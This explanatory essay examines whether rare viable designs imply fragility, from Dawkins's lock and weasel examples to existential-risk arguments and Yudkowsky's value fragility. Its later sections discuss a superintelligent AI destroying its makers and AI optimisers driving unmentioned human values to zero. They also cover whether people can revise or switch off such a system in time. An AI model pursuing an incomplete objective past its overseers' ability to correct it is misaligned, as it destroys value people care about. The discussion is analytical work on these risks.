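# Do failure states vastly outnumber viable designs, and does that make good outcomes fragile?

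## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Biologists and engineers often observe that far more arrangements of parts fail than work. Some writers on existential risk, the study of threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, infer from this that survival, or a good long-term future, is a small target that people could easily miss. That inference is about what will happen, so it needs more support than a count of possible arrangements.

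The best-known wording of the claim comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that however many ways of being alive there may be, there are "vastly more ways of being dead, or rather not alive". He was trying to define complexity. An airliner and a mountain both have many parts in an arrangement that chance would be most unlikely to repeat, but only the airliner seems complex. Dawkins attributes the difference to the fact that people can say in advance what an airliner has to do, whereas nobody specified the exact shape of Mont Blanc before it existed. He then considers the objection that this is still hindsight, since a random lump of cells that can't fly like a swallow might turn out to be good at something else, such as burrowing. He replies that biology has a general standard, which is that at least some organisms of a given kind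 must live long enough to reproduce. He argues that someone could throw cells together for a billion years and never get a lump that met this standard.

Dawkins argued that working bodies are so scarce among possible bodies that no single act of chance can have produced them, so biology needs another explanation. His explanation is cumulative selection, in which each round of sorting starts from the survivors of the previous round. Nothing in the passage implies that living things, once they exist, are about to die.

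The idea is much older than Darwin. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that it is easy to miss the mark and difficult to hit it because one can fail in many ways and succeed in only one. He was writing about moral virtue, which he placed between feeling too much and too little fear, anger or pity. The right point differs from person to person, just as the right amount of food for a champion wrestler is too much for a beginner.

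A related modern idea, the "Anna Karenina principle", takes its name from the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Jared Diamond adapted the sentence in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) to explain why people have domesticated so few large animals. In his version, quoted in LitCharts' guide to the book, domesticable animals "are all alike". A species must eat what farmers can supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a tolerable temper, not panic, and live in groups with a hierarchy that humans can take over. Zebras would have been useful, but they are too bad-tempered. Writers now use the term for any case in which missing one of several conditions is enough for failure.

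### The terms, with a bicycle lock as the example

Dawkins had a bicycle lock with 4,096 possible combinations, which is what four wheels with eight positions each would give. Only one combination, 1207, opened it. This simple example can illustrate all the terms that the larger arguments need.

The *design space* is the set of all possible arrangements of a kind of thing, which for the lock means its 4,096 positions. A *viable design* is an arrangement that meets a stated standard, such as opening the lock, and every other arrangement is a *failure state*. The standard has to be stated because the number of viable designs depends on it. If the owner only wants the wheels to show an odd number, half the positions are viable. Some of the imbalance between success and failure arises only because people define success narrowly and count everything else as failure.

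A *measure* is a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space. For someone who spins the wheels blindly, each position has a weight of 1 in 4,096. A thief who suspects that owners like easy patterns would put more weight on 1234. "Most positions" has no meaning without a measure, and the choice of measure is in dispute for possible futures, though not for locks.

Two designs are *neighbours* if one small change turns one into the other. On a combination lock with four wheels, if the small change is one click of one wheel, 1207 has eight neighbours, two for each wheel. In a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, the small change is usually replacing one amino acid with another. Dawkins wrote a computer program that drew insect-like and tree-like figures from nine numbers, which he called genes. Neighbouring figures differed by one unit in one gene, so each figure had eighteen neighbours.

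A *fitness landscape* is a design space in which each design has a height that shows how well it works. For a good lock with four wheels and eight settings on each, the landscape is a flat plain with one spike, because a position with three correct wheels is as useless as a position with none. If a worn lock of the same kind loosens slightly for each correct wheel, a thief can find the settings one wheel at a time, in at most 32 trials. Each lock has 4,096 positions, and only one opens it, but a search that might take all day on the good lock takes a few minutes on the worn one.

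### The arithmetic behind the claim

Suppose that a design must meet *n* conditions to succeed, and that each holds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The share of designs that succeed is then *p*ⁿ. With 100 conditions at 0.9 each, the share is about 0.00003, or one design in roughly 38,000, even though each condition is likely to hold.

| Conditions needed | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 |
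|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

The result is very sensitive to *p*. With 100 conditions, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from almost zero to more than one in three. Anyone who applies the formula to a real case therefore needs good estimates of the separate probabilities, not just a rough sense that "many things have to go right".

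Dawkins gives two examples. A monkey typing at random on 27 keys has a (1/27)²⁸ chance, about 1 in 10⁴⁰, of producing the 28 characters of "Methinks it is like a weasel" on each try. One of the four chains in haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood, has 146 amino acids, each of which could be any of 20 kinds, so there are about 10¹⁹⁰ possible chains. Taking 1 in 10¹⁹⁰ as the chance of success assumes that only one exact sequence works. If others also carry oxygen, the viable share is larger, and we can only find out how much larger by measuring it.

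A *counting argument* is an inference from "there are more Xs than Ys in the space" to "we should expect an X". A counting argument based on *p*ⁿ depends on three assumptions.

Independence is the easiest assumption to overlook. Conditions often share causes. For example, an engineer who checks one weld carefully tends to check them all. If a hundred conditions each hold with probability 0.9 but are always met or missed together, the share of successes is 0.9. If meeting some conditions makes others harder to meet, the share can be zero. The separate probabilities alone show only that the share is between 0 and 0.9, and independence is the special case that gives 0.00003.

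The formula also counts a design as a success only if every condition holds. If the design has enough redundancy to work when any 85 of the 100 conditions hold, the share of successes rises from 0.00003 to about 0.96. Dawkins disputes the all-or-nothing assumption. C. E. Raven had argued that the cuckoo's way of life needs several habits at once (the mother lays in other birds' nests, the chick throws out the host's young), that each habit is useless without the rest, and that the odds against the whole set are astronomical. Others have argued that the eye works as a whole or not at all. Dawkins points to people who wear glasses, and to a woman who had lost both lenses to cataract operations but could still tell when she was about to walk into a wall. Vision that is 5 per cent as good as normal is better than blindness, and 6 per cent is better than 5. This is convincing for the eye, but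 Dawkins asserts without showing it that a rudimentary version of the cuckoo's habits would have helped. Some things, such as a good lock, do work completely or not at all, so the assumption has to be judged case by case.

The last assumption is random choice, meaning that something draws a design blindly from the space, according to the measure. Dawkins tested what happens without it. His program started from 28 random characters, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the weasel sentence, and copied that one in turn. In three runs it reached the sentence after 43, 64 and 41 generations. Blind typing at the same speed would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. Dawkins warns that the program is misleading because it compared each copy with a distant target, whereas evolution has no target and survival in each generation determines what is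 kept. The lesson about searching still holds without a target, as long as there are small improvements that the process can detect and keep, as with the worn lock.

The same point holds for Dawkins's nine-gene figures. Each gene has 19 possible values, so there are 19⁹ possible figures, about 323 billion (Dawkins says half a trillion). A random leap has a 1 in 323 billion chance of landing on a particular figure, such as the scorpion, but a walk from his "insect" to the scorpion takes as few as 30 single steps.

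### Why rare does not yet mean fragile

Viable designs are *rare* if they make up a small share of the space of possible designs. A viable design is *fragile* if a small change is likely to make it fail. Rarity depends on the whole space, while fragility depends only on the designs a small change away from the one in hand. Either property can occur without the other.

Adding 96 dummy wheels that connect to nothing to the same lock leaves the share of positions that open it at 1 in 4,096. But once the lock is set correctly, moving a randomly chosen wheel by one click loses the setting only 4% of the time, so the design is rare but fairly sturdy. Another four-wheel lock might open whenever its digits add up to an even number. Half of all positions would open it, but a single click of any wheel in either direction would shut it again, so viable designs would be as common as failures and as fragile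 as they could be.

Aristotle and Dawkins both allow that a good state can be rare without being fragile. Aristotle thought virtue hard to hit, but he also held that a just act must come from a "firm and unchangeable character", so for him the state that is hard to reach is also hard to lose. Discussing mutation, Dawkins writes that a large random jump away from a living parent will almost certainly end in death and that a small one is still quite likely to, but that the risk falls as the jump gets smaller. The share of possible arrangements that are alive is the same for every jump, so the difference in risk comes from how far the jump goes from a design that already works.

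Rarity implies fragility if viable designs are scattered at random through the space of possible designs. Each neighbour of a viable design is then no more likely to work than a design drawn at random, so when viable designs are rare, nearly every small change causes failure. But if viable designs form clusters or connected paths, each can have many viable neighbours, however small their share of the whole space. Whether viable designs are isolated therefore has to be investigated separately for proteins, machines and societies, and can't be inferred from *p*ⁿ.

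Added complexity might make a system more or less safe, depending on what the new parts do. In the formula, each added condition lowers the share of viable designs, as long as *p* stays the same and every part is indispensable. But an added part may be a spare or may repair the others, which makes the larger system safer.

The chance of reaching a viable design also depends heavily on the selection process. The bicycle's owner opens the lock on the first try because she knows the combination, however many wrong ones there are. Natural selection operates without such knowledge, but it retains what works. A process that selects for something other than the stated standard could miss viable designs even where they are plentiful.

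It also matters whether failure can be undone. A wrong guess at a bicycle lock wastes only a few seconds, but extinction is permanent. Suppose a working system has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each period. If failure is an *absorbing state*, one that a system never leaves after entering it, the chance of lasting 100 periods is 0.99 to the power 100, about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If a failed system instead has an even chance of recovering in each period, it will be working about 98 per cent of the time in the long run, even though the rate of failure is the same.

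## The view that survival is a rare exception

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by mid-March 2026, extends this kind of counting from locks and proteins to civilisations. Its author, who has also written a book on the mathematics of extreme random shocks, argues that extinction is the strong default for any civilisation. The thesis concerns civilisations in general, so it is meant to hold even in a world where nobody had thought of AI or built a nuclear weapon.

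The author is less certain of these claims than the essay sounds. In a preface, the author warns that the full model "can easily be wrong", asks readers to put "it seems plausible that" in front of every claim, and admits that parts of the argument may rest on frustration with the state of the world. The author claims only that the chance of the model being substantially right is too large to ignore. Much of the essay concerns competition, weak feedback and compounding risk, which affect whether people can correct failures in time. The rest argues from the number and arrangement of possible states.

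### Broken watches and the need for a mechanism

The parts of a watch can be arranged in a vast number of ways, and very few of them make a working watch. The author thinks the same is true of any complex system, and calls the set of states in which a civilisation survives for long "astronomically small" compared with all its possible states. The author doesn't estimate that share or say how to measure it. But the claim is hard to deny if it is read broadly enough, since almost any random rearrangement of a city's atoms would destroy the city.

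The author appeals to entropy to get from the count to a forecast. The textbook case is gas in a box. Each molecule moves freely and is as likely to be in the left half as in the right, so the chance of finding 100 molecules all on the left is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The gas spreads out without being pushed because the molecules actually move through all the arrangements, and in nearly all of them the gas is spread out.

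The parts of a watch in a drawer stay where the screws hold them until a spring weakens or the oil dries. They don't move at random among possible arrangements, so how soon the watch stops depends on wear, not on the number of broken arrangements. A watch with 200 parts has far more broken arrangements than one with 20, but it may still last longer.

The author argues that things go right only while some specific and powerful mechanism keeps them that way. A human body, for example, has evolved systems that keep its temperature, acidity and blood oxygen within narrow limits, and it soon dies without them. The author concludes that "most likely" no comparable mechanism keeps a civilisation alive.

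Whether the rarity of viable states makes good outcomes fragile depends far more on whether some mechanism keeps a civilisation in those states than on how rare they are. With a good enough mechanism, a civilisation can stay in a tiny set of states indefinitely, as bodies do for decades. The author accepts something close to this elsewhere in the essay. After arguing that repeated extreme shocks drive a system to zero, the author concedes that, by the same argument, every organism and species would be doomed whatever it did, and concludes that the ones that last must have something that corrects them.

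In the comments on *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, Donald Hobson points out that mosquitoes are complex systems too, so by the same logic they should be very easy to wipe out, but they aren't. He also names several examples of the missing mechanism: people can reproduce and rebuild, they adapt by evolution and intelligence, and they make decisions, alone and together.

A watch stops when one essential part breaks, but a mosquito species dies out only when every breeding population does, so multiplying probabilities now favours survival. If a species lives in 20 separate places, and each population has an even chance of dying out in a bad century, the chance of losing them all is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Extinction is the rare exception if survival means that some people live on, but survival might be the exception again under a stricter definition, such as industrial civilisation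 continuing without a break. The author sometimes writes about extinction and sometimes about a civilisation's survival, and the two need separate estimates.

The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that populations die out independently. A large asteroid or an engineered plague could strike every population at once, and then 20 populations might be no safer than one. The author has such threats in mind and describes survival as a weakest-link problem, in which each country's fate depends on what all the others do. Hobson refutes the general claim that complex things are easy to destroy, but how many threats could reach everyone is a factual question that can't be settled with the examples of the watch and the mosquito.

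### What observers should expect

The author discounts humanity's survival so far as evidence against a lethal reality by combining two principles. According to the anthropic principle, observers necessarily find themselves in conditions that permit observers, so friendly surroundings should not be surprising. According to the Copernican principle, observers should expect their position to be typical. The author adds the premise that there are vastly more ways for a universe to barely permit observers than to be friendly to them throughout. If all three hold, people should expect a universe "friendly enough to produce us and not much more than that".

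On this view, the steady Sun, the Earth's magnetic field and the large Moon that stabilises the planet's tilt are part of a small bubble of survivable conditions. Anyone who leaves it, whether for deep space, the far future or an untried technology, should expect lethal conditions by default. The author notes that this view resembles the fragile world hypothesis, David Manheim's account of the dangers of growing complexity.

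Hobson calls the premise about universes "a complicated and nontrivial assumption" that might be true, but he sees no reason to think it must be. The essay illustrates the premise with a 2012 review by Barnes, which it reports as finding that only a very small set of possible physical laws, constants and starting conditions lets intelligent life evolve. Hobson doubts that anyone knows enough physics to conclude this. He thinks nobody can yet rule out life based on nuclear reactions on the surface of neutron stars in this universe, let alone life in universes with other laws. Even if Barnes is right that few universes produce observers, it would take a further count to show that most of those few are hostile to observers who already exist.

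The author also assumes that a typical observer lives in a typical universe, which may be false if friendly universes contain more observers. Suppose there are 100 universes that barely permit life for every friendly one, but the friendly one produces 1,000 times as many observers as each of the others. Then 1,000 out of every 1,100 observers, or 91 per cent, live in the friendly universe, and a typical observer should expect to be one of them. These numbers are invented, but the author needs some reason to think that most observers actually live in universes that barely permit life.

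Hobson also thinks an industrial civilisation could sustain itself in more universes than could have evolved its founders. Early humans needed the right kind of flint and large herbivores to eat, but an industrial civilisation needs neither. If so, even a universe that could only just produce people might meet the conditions for their survival by a wide margin.

Another commenter objected to the appeal to selection. Observers are bound to find themselves alive, but they needn't find other animals, nations and organisations alive, and many animals have lasted for millions of years. The author replied that the anthropic explanation was secondary. The commenter answered that it had seemed central, because the hypothesis first has to explain why anyone is alive at all. The objection works against part of the author's case, because selection can't explain why species that humans could have done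 without have endured. It could still explain why no comet has sterilised the Earth, since that would have killed humans along with every other species.

The author has a better argument that humanity is near a threshold, one that doesn't depend on counting universes. Intelligence, tool use and social life grew because they helped individuals compete, and civilisation began as soon as they passed the minimum it requires. A new civilisation should therefore be about as unintelligent as a civilisation can be. In a footnote, the author allows that selection may keep raising intelligence afterwards, and so claims only "near the minimum". This is plausible, since a trait that rises slowly will still be close to a threshold it has only just crossed. But this threshold is the intelligence needed to start a civilisation. Keeping one going may take more or less intelligence, and people can get better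 at it by accumulating knowledge, without any change in their brains.

The author also mentions the doomsday argument, whose conclusion agrees with the thesis, but doesn't use it as support. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. A randomly chosen person has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is small, and a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is large. Learning that one is among them therefore makes the small total 1,000 times as likely as the large one. Philosophers who accept the *self-indication assumption* hold that a person's existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. That favours the large total by the same factor of 1,000, so the two effects cancel. The author acknowledges this dispute but doesn't try to resolve it.

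### How near the edge is

The last step is geometrical. The author writes that in a space with many dimensions, most of the volume of a small viable region lies near its boundary, so typical observers live near the edge of what they can survive. Hobson accepts the geometry. In a cube with sides of length 1, the points at least 0.05 from every face form a smaller cube with sides of 0.9. In *n* dimensions, the smaller cube has a volume of 0.9ⁿ, and the rest of the original cube lies within 0.05 of a face.

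| Dimensions | Share of the volume within 5% of a side from some face |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 99.997% |

This is the *p*ⁿ formula again, with *p* = 0.9 as the chance of being well clear of both faces in one dimension. The result doesn't depend on the size of the cube, so it doesn't require survival to be rare. Nearly all viable states would lie close to some face even if they filled most of the space. The cube's size matters only relative to how far the occupant is likely to move.

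A random point in the 50-dimensional cube is on average about 1 per cent of a side from its nearest face, but half a side from a face chosen in advance. If one randomly chosen coordinate shifts up or down by 5 per cent of a side, the point leaves the cube 5 per cent of the time, the same as in a cube with one dimension. If all 50 coordinates shift by that amount, each in a random direction, it leaves 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

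The author's warning about stepping outside the bubble "in any direction" is therefore too strong for a small change in one condition. It is much more convincing for changes in many conditions at once. The author observes that powerful agents alter their surroundings dramatically, often before they understand the effects. An industrial civilisation changes its air, technology, diseases and institutions together. People's survival so far shows that past conditions were tolerable, but it doesn't show that the conditions they are now creating will be. However, the 92 per cent figure comes from 50 blind shifts. People who see a change going badly can sometimes stop or reverse it, and then the figure no longer applies.

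Hobson's own objection is that the edge of the viable region is dangerous only to something that might cross it. Suppose life needs stars, and stars could not exist if the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, were very slightly weaker. This universe would then be close to the edge, but nobody would be at risk from that, because the force isn't weakening. The author offers physics only as an illustration, so the objection doesn't refute the author's claims about climates, technologies and institutions. Those do change, but the author doesn't estimate where their limits lie or how close civilisation is to them now.

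The calculation also treats every viable point as equally likely, whereas living things may stay away from the edge of the viable region. A later forum post, *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains* (2026), describes cells with spare room inside. Such a cell may hold toxic waste without much harm and remove it slowly, because the same number of toxic molecules would raise the concentration more in a tightly packed cell. The spare room may also let the cell add ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, when food is plentiful. A cell with these reserves is further from its limits than a random viable cell.

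### Extinction as a possibility and as a default

Other writers on existential risk call humanity's future fragile without counting states. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast summary from Hear This Idea, draws on an interview with Moynihan, a historian of the idea of human extinction. He found that for most of Western history people assumed that value could not vanish from the world for good. Aristotle supposed each art and science had developed and perished infinitely often, and Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one other planet in the solar system had inhabitants. Fossils of extinct species helped end that confidence. The modern view is that humanity's potential is "both vast and fragile", because no law of nature or outside power protects it. Someone who holds this view can still think survival is likely, because denying that survival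 is guaranteed is a much weaker claim than saying extinction is the default.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates existential risk cause by cause. His estimates, reproduced by Hear This Idea, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years at about 1 in 6. All natural risks together contribute only about 1 in 10,000. Human-made risks account for nearly all the rest, led by unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. These are one person's judgements, and they cover permanent ruin as well as extinction. They are hard to reconcile with the view that people can barely survive in the universe, since at 1 in 10,000 per century a natural catastrophe would happen about once every million years. They fit better with the claim that danger comes from leaving tested conditions, because Ord puts human-made risk more than 1,600 times higher than natural risk.

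A separate tradition concerns how rarely intelligent life appears. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom the podcast summary quotes, imagined running the history of life again and argued that in many plausible reruns nothing with human intelligence would evolve. He concluded that *Homo sapiens* is "an entity, not a tendency". If he was right, extinction would be a greater loss, because no other species could be relied on to take humanity's place, but it would be no more probable.

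The same distinction affects what people can infer from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. One explanation is a *Great Filter*, a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads across its galaxy. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it would be powerful evidence for the view in *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*. The paper leans towards a filter ahead because of recent biological evidence, but acknowledges that a superintelligent AI that destroyed its makers could not be the filter, because the AI would itself have spread through the visible universe. If intelligence seldom evolves, as Gould thought, the filter may already be behind humanity, and the absence of alien civilisations would then not be evidence about how long civilisations last.

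## The view that human values are a small target

A superintelligent AI that replaced its makers and spread through the galaxy would have survived in a sense, but whether it built anything worthwhile would depend on its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that most possible goals lead to worthless futures, and that even goals very close to human ones can. Here the design space is the set of goals that could steer the future, and a goal is viable if pursuing it leads to a future that people would think good after careful reflection.

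### A map of possible minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, draws the space of possible minds as a sphere. Humanity is a tiny dot in it, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that are smarter than people but still recognisably people, and a larger region around that contains minds that those might grow into. The rest of the sphere is every other kind of mind. He compares calling all of this "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

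The idea predates Yudkowsky's diagram. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) credits Aaron Sloman with describing the structure of the space of possible minds in 1984. Yampolskiy treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. If so, the size of the human dot is meaningless without a measure, which the diagram lacks. The diagram makes it vivid that very alien minds are possible, but it doesn't show that people trying to build a decent mind would get an alien one, which is why critics call this a counting argument.

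Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (last edited in 2016) explains the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. But he accepts that if good goals were nearly as simple to specify as the paperclip goal, building a good AI might not be especially hard, however many bad ones were possible. So he also needs to show that human values take a lot of information to specify, and that getting a little of it wrong can ruin the result.

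### How much there is to specify

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, and adventure and novelty. Yudkowsky argues that these don't reduce to one another, so freedom, for example, isn't just a means to happiness. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness could produce more of it without freedom, by filling the universe with brains set to maximum happiness.

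He also argues that we should expect attempts to reduce human values to one simple principle to fail, because most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes, though the share is nearer 1 in 10²⁴, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But this arithmetic applies to strings drawn at random, and the strings people care about are seldom random. A good compression program can shrink a long English text to well under half its length. Frankena's list is better evidence, because anyone who proposes a single principle has to explain why the other items seem to matter.

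Yudkowsky thinks a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work for learning very different kinds of facts. Evolution selected people for finding fruit trees and avoiding poisonous snakes, and the same principles let their descendants work out how the planets move. He thinks values have no such shared principles. If he is right, an AI could behave well on a varied set of moral problems and still fail on the next one. Whether training works like this is an empirical question.

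Even if values are complex, they needn't be fragile. A photograph may take up millions of bytes, yet changing a few of its pixels rarely spoils it, while a much shorter computer program may stop working when one character changes. Yudkowsky's argument requires values to be more like the program. He suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may create none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it, for instance if the missing bytes contain the requirement that somebody be conscious.

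### One omission, no value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. He expects a future without this inheritance to be dull, but he doesn't think a good future has to look human. If things go right, he expects a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't begin to understand.

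Yudkowsky gives three examples. A mind with almost every human value except boredom might find the best experience it could and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they are about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether the third is possible.

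Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. How much danger this implies depends on how many values are essential and how many get left out, and he estimates neither number. Suppose there are 100 components of value, and losing any one of five would destroy everything. Omitting one component at random would then destroy everything 5 per cent of the time, while omitting 20 at random would do so 68 per cent of the time.

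He answers the objection that a superintelligence would see how pointless endless repetition is. It would be pointless by human standards, but a mind without those standards would have no reason to rewrite its goals to fit them. He also doesn't think that boredom's usefulness means every capable mind must have it. An agent that cared only about food might try 30 restaurants in a new city to find the best, then eat there forever. Exploring is useful while there is more to learn, but the human taste for novelty goes beyond that. This is a convincing argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee boredom, but it doesn't show how likely people are to build a mind that lacks it.

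Yudkowsky also thinks the loss would be permanent, because nothing would be left that wanted to bring the lost values back. In the terms used earlier, a future shaped by the wrong goals would be an absorbing state. Much of the danger in his examples depends on this assumption, since people could fix a missing value if they noticed it while they still had control.

### Why the strength of optimisation matters

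In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws from Yudkowsky the broader lesson that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead to worthless or horrible outcomes. He has since stated *value fragility* as a claim about any two agents whose values differ slightly. Each should expect a future optimised very intensely for the other's values to be poor by its own standards.

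The word "intensely" matters because people with different values often approve of the same things in ordinary life. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then branch off to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. Alexander suggests that if each group took one principle as far as it would go, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might spend all their time singing praises inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

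Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is *extremal Goodhart*. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose the true values and slightly wrong ones rank familiar options similarly. A very powerful optimiser searches far beyond familiar options, where the two rankings may no longer be related at all. If they aren't, the fact that a state is the best by the wrong values is no evidence of how good it is by the true ones. Its expected value is then about that of a random arrangement of matter, which most people consider worthless.

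Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to say when and why the two rankings diverge. If the scores that the wrong values assign to states are never off by more than some amount *e*, the top-scoring state is at most 2*e* worse than the truly best one, since the first can be overrated by at most *e* and the second underrated by at most *e*. Extreme optimisation can therefore be disastrous only if the wrong values give a badly wrong score to some state that the optimiser can reach.

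*On the fragility of values*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that values are fragile while someone is defining them and fairly robust afterwards. Suppose the true value of a world is the lowest of 100 scores, for friendship, love, autonomy and so on. An AI whose definition leaves out only autonomy has no reason to raise autonomy above zero. The world it makes could score very high by its own definition and would be worth nothing by the true one, even though the two definitions share 99 of their 100 parts. If an AI instead has the complete definition plus a stray extra goal that can add at most one point, its world falls at most one point short of the best.

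### Two goods and a fixed budget

A smaller example shows how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose a world has two goods, in amounts *a* and *b*, and can produce 100 units between them. The true value is the square root of *ab*, so each good is worthless without the other. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 50.

An optimiser whose objective omits *b* makes 100 units of *a* and none of *b*, so the value is 0. One that includes both goods but gives *b* a fifth of its proper weight maximises 0.9 log *a* + 0.1 log *b*. It makes 90 units of *a* and 10 of *b*, for a value of √900, or 30, which is 40 per cent less than the 50 that equal weights would give.

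| Weight on *a* | Split chosen | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60 and 40 | 49 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80 and 20 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90 and 10 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99 and 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 and 0 | 0 | 0% |

Small errors in the weights reduce the value very little, because it changes slowly near the best split. More power doesn't change the shares. With 1,000,000 units to spend, the optimiser with a weight of 0.9 still reaches 60 per cent of the best possible value, which is 6,000 times the most that 100 units could produce, while the optimiser that ignores *b* still produces nothing of value.

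How much value is lost by leaving out a whole good depends on the formula for true value. If the true value were √*a* + √*b*, the best split would give 14.1 and making only *a* would give 10, a loss of 29 per cent. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because other goods do seem worthless without consciousness. A future without adventure, which is also on Frankena's list, seems worse but not worthless.

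### What happens to the attributes left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about omission. In their model, a person cares about some number of attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot acts on the world with an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The robot improves the world by its own objective step by step, without limit.

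They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could do better by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

The final state isn't necessarily bad, but they give a condition under which it must be. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the person's utility and the resource cost are each a sum of separate terms, and each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility per unit of resources than the last. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings the person's utility below any given level, provided that an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. They also prove that if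 the condition fails, the guarantee doesn't hold for some incomplete objective.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective because the others are hard to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, overall utility rises at first and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include, so early improvement can't show that an objective is safe.

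The proviso about how far attributes can fall matters. In the website example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is 29 per cent below the best outcome, which is far from catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result supports Yudkowsky's view only for attributes whose loss outweighs all the gains elsewhere.

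The model also assumes that attributes missing from the objective always compete with those in it, but some might be by-products of pursuing it. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* notes that people aren't trying to maximise carbon dioxide but produce a great deal of it. An AI that wanted discoveries might keep conscious scientists if consciousness helped them to discover things. The essay's author replies that most things nobody is trying to make don't get made, pointing out that people mass-produce only a few of all possible molecules. That seems right for values in general, but any particular value might still come as a by-product.

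Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold the missing attributes constant, so that gains on its objective can be real gains, but nobody knows how to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this gives no benefit, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. But if the robot doesn't waste resources, and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, the person can secure steady improvement by always basing the objective on the attributes that matter most at the time.

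In the example with two goods, suppose the world starts with 20 units of *a* and 80 of *b*, which is worth 40. An optimiser that maximises only *a* at first improves the world, reaching the best possible state at 50 units of each, but if it continues, it makes the world worse until it reaches the worst state, with 100 units of *a* and none of *b*. How well this faulty objective turns out therefore depends on whether anyone can still stop the optimiser.

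### Errors that aren't omissions

Katja Grace, who studies the likely effects of AI, objected in 2019 that the usual examples involve a very particular kind of mistake, in which someone writes down a description of human values and leaves out boredom or consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces makes different errors, and what it identifies as a face would usually look very much like one to a person. She guesses that values learned this way would still be somewhat wrong but much less likely to destroy everything.

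One way to test this view is to search for whatever a learning system rates most highly. By the time Grace wrote, researchers had tried this with image-recognition networks and found that simply searching for the image that most strongly activates part of a network tends to produce noise and nonsensical patterns. This supports the extremal Goodhart argument, because a network can be right about ordinary pictures and very wrong about the one it rates highest. But those networks had not been trained to judge strange images sensibly, and a system that kept learning while it searched might correct such errors.

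Grace also doubts that an AI would take over suddenly with its values fixed forever. If AI systems instead spread gradually while people keep modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. She notes that many individuals, companies and political processes already have aims that differ from broad human values, and that law and social pressure keep redirecting them. Others replied that these restraints work partly because no one today is much more powerful than everyone else, and that an AI might be.

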